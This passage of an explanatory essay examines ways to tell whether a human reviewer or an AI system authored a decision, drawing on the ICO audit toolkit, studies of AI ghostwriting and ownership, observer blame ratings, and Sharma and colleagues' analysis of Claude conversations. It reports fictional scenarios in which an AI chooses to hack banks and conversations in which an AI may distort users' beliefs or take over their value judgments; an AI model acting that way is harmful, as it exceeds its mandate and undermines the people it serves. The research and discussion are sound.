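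The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, offers some precedent. It lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which reviewers who disagree with the AI system receive deliberately misleading information to test whether they stick to their own judgment. The toolkit also recommends manageable caseloads and a log of overrides with reasons, neither of which involves deception.

The case for planting errors is that the company otherwise doesn't know how many real errors its reviewers miss. If ten in 360 get through, the affected applicants already bear a risk that nobody has measured or told them about. Planting errors is easiest to justify if the company plans to act on the result, for example by having a second person read every application marked for rejection.

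### Asking people whether the decision was theirs

People's feelings of ownership, their public claims and their actual contributions can all differ, so asking the reviewer "Was this your decision?" may not establish who made it, though it would be much easier than running a test.

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, ran an early experiment in July 2022 on whether people credit AI for text it helped write. Thirty people each produced four postcards from New York and published them on a website. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of one written by the language model GPT-3, chose another from three GPT-3 texts, and accepted the last without changes. Participants tended to say that the AI-written texts should belong to the AI. But when they filled in a blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for any given method. For the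 postcard they had accepted unchanged, 23 left it out.

In a second experiment, 96 people chose an author for a postcard from a menu that included the AI, and 71 (74%) named the AI. The menu may explain much of the change, although the experiments also differed in other ways. The correlation between feeling that the text belonged to the AI and naming the AI as an author was only 0.24. Draxler and colleagues acknowledge that postcards about an imaginary trip are an artificial task. Still, the results are a reason for caution about signatures. An "approved by" box on an appointment form has no space for the AI system, so it will contain a human name regardless of who or what made the decision.

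Later research has found that people's sense of ownership depends on more than how much they contribute. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites a study in which it also depended on whether the AI's suggestions sounded hesitant or assertive. Requiring longer prompts can restore some of the lost ownership, according to work cited in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026). *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that attaching AI comments to the relevant passages made writers feel more agency and ownership. Some writers in *TombWriter* (2026) claimed ownership of text that they said did not sound like them, while the postcard writers put their names to text they did not feel they owned. A software company could probably make reviewers feel more like authors by redesigning the interface.

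The best evidence in favour of questionnaires is that students' average ratings of their own contribution were close to the measured shares in the quality-inspection experiment. But Douer and Meyer found that only about 32% of the experimental conditions' effect on those ratings came through the students' actual contribution. The strongest influence they identified was how good the students thought the aid was. A reviewer who overrates an AI system might therefore underestimate their own part in its decisions.

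### Asking observers

Outside observers have no pride at stake, but their judgments depend heavily on the description they receive. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants rated the parties in stories about bank hacking from 0 to 100. When a user told an AI system to make money by hacking banks, participants rated the user 82 for causality and 87 for blame, and the AI 62 and 47. When the AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out, participants again rated the human higher, 83 to 57 for causality.

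In another version, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. The user's causality rating was 51 when the story described one AI system, but 25 when it described a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. The user did the same thing in both stories. Adding the AI's developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

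The crimes were fictional, and the ratings measured causality and blame rather than authorship. But a panel judging a hiring decision could easily make a similar mistake. It might give the reviewer less credit if the vendor described its product as a screening module, a ranking module and an explanation module than if the vendor called it one system.

### Reading conversation records

Many people now make decisions while talking to a chatbot, and the transcript shows what they asked for. The largest attempt to judge from such records whether people hand over their judgment is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on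 three scales:

- whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality
- whether the user delegated moral judgments to the AI
- whether the user delegated actions or decisions that involve their values.

Severe cases were rare on all three scales. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. In many cases of delegated action, the AI wrote a complete message to a partner or family member, and the user appeared to send it unchanged.

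Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, they found evidence that users had acted against their own values, such as a user sending an AI-drafted message and then writing "it wasn't me". This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

The method has several weaknesses. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, and only conversations with Claude. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but being within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would meet it except when the human rating was "severe". Sharma and McCain also worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

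The study measures something slightly different from authorship. Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their value judgments or actions depart from their own values. If someone lets the AI decide whether to leave a job, and it picks what they would have wanted, they may not be disempowered, but they didn't author the decision. A transcript also doesn't show what someone had decided before they started typing, so a person who has resolved to resign and wants help with the wording can look very similar to one who is following the AI's instructions.

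User satisfaction doesn't help distinguish these cases. In a different sample, made up of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. Ratings were much lower where there were signs that users had acted against their values, which suggests that people object mainly once they have regrets.

A hiring desk could similarly search its records for who first suggested each candidate and whether the reviewer asked the AI system whom to appoint. This would be an easy way to find decisions that deserve a closer look. It would work less well once reviewers knew about it, because they could ask a chatbot on their own phones instead.
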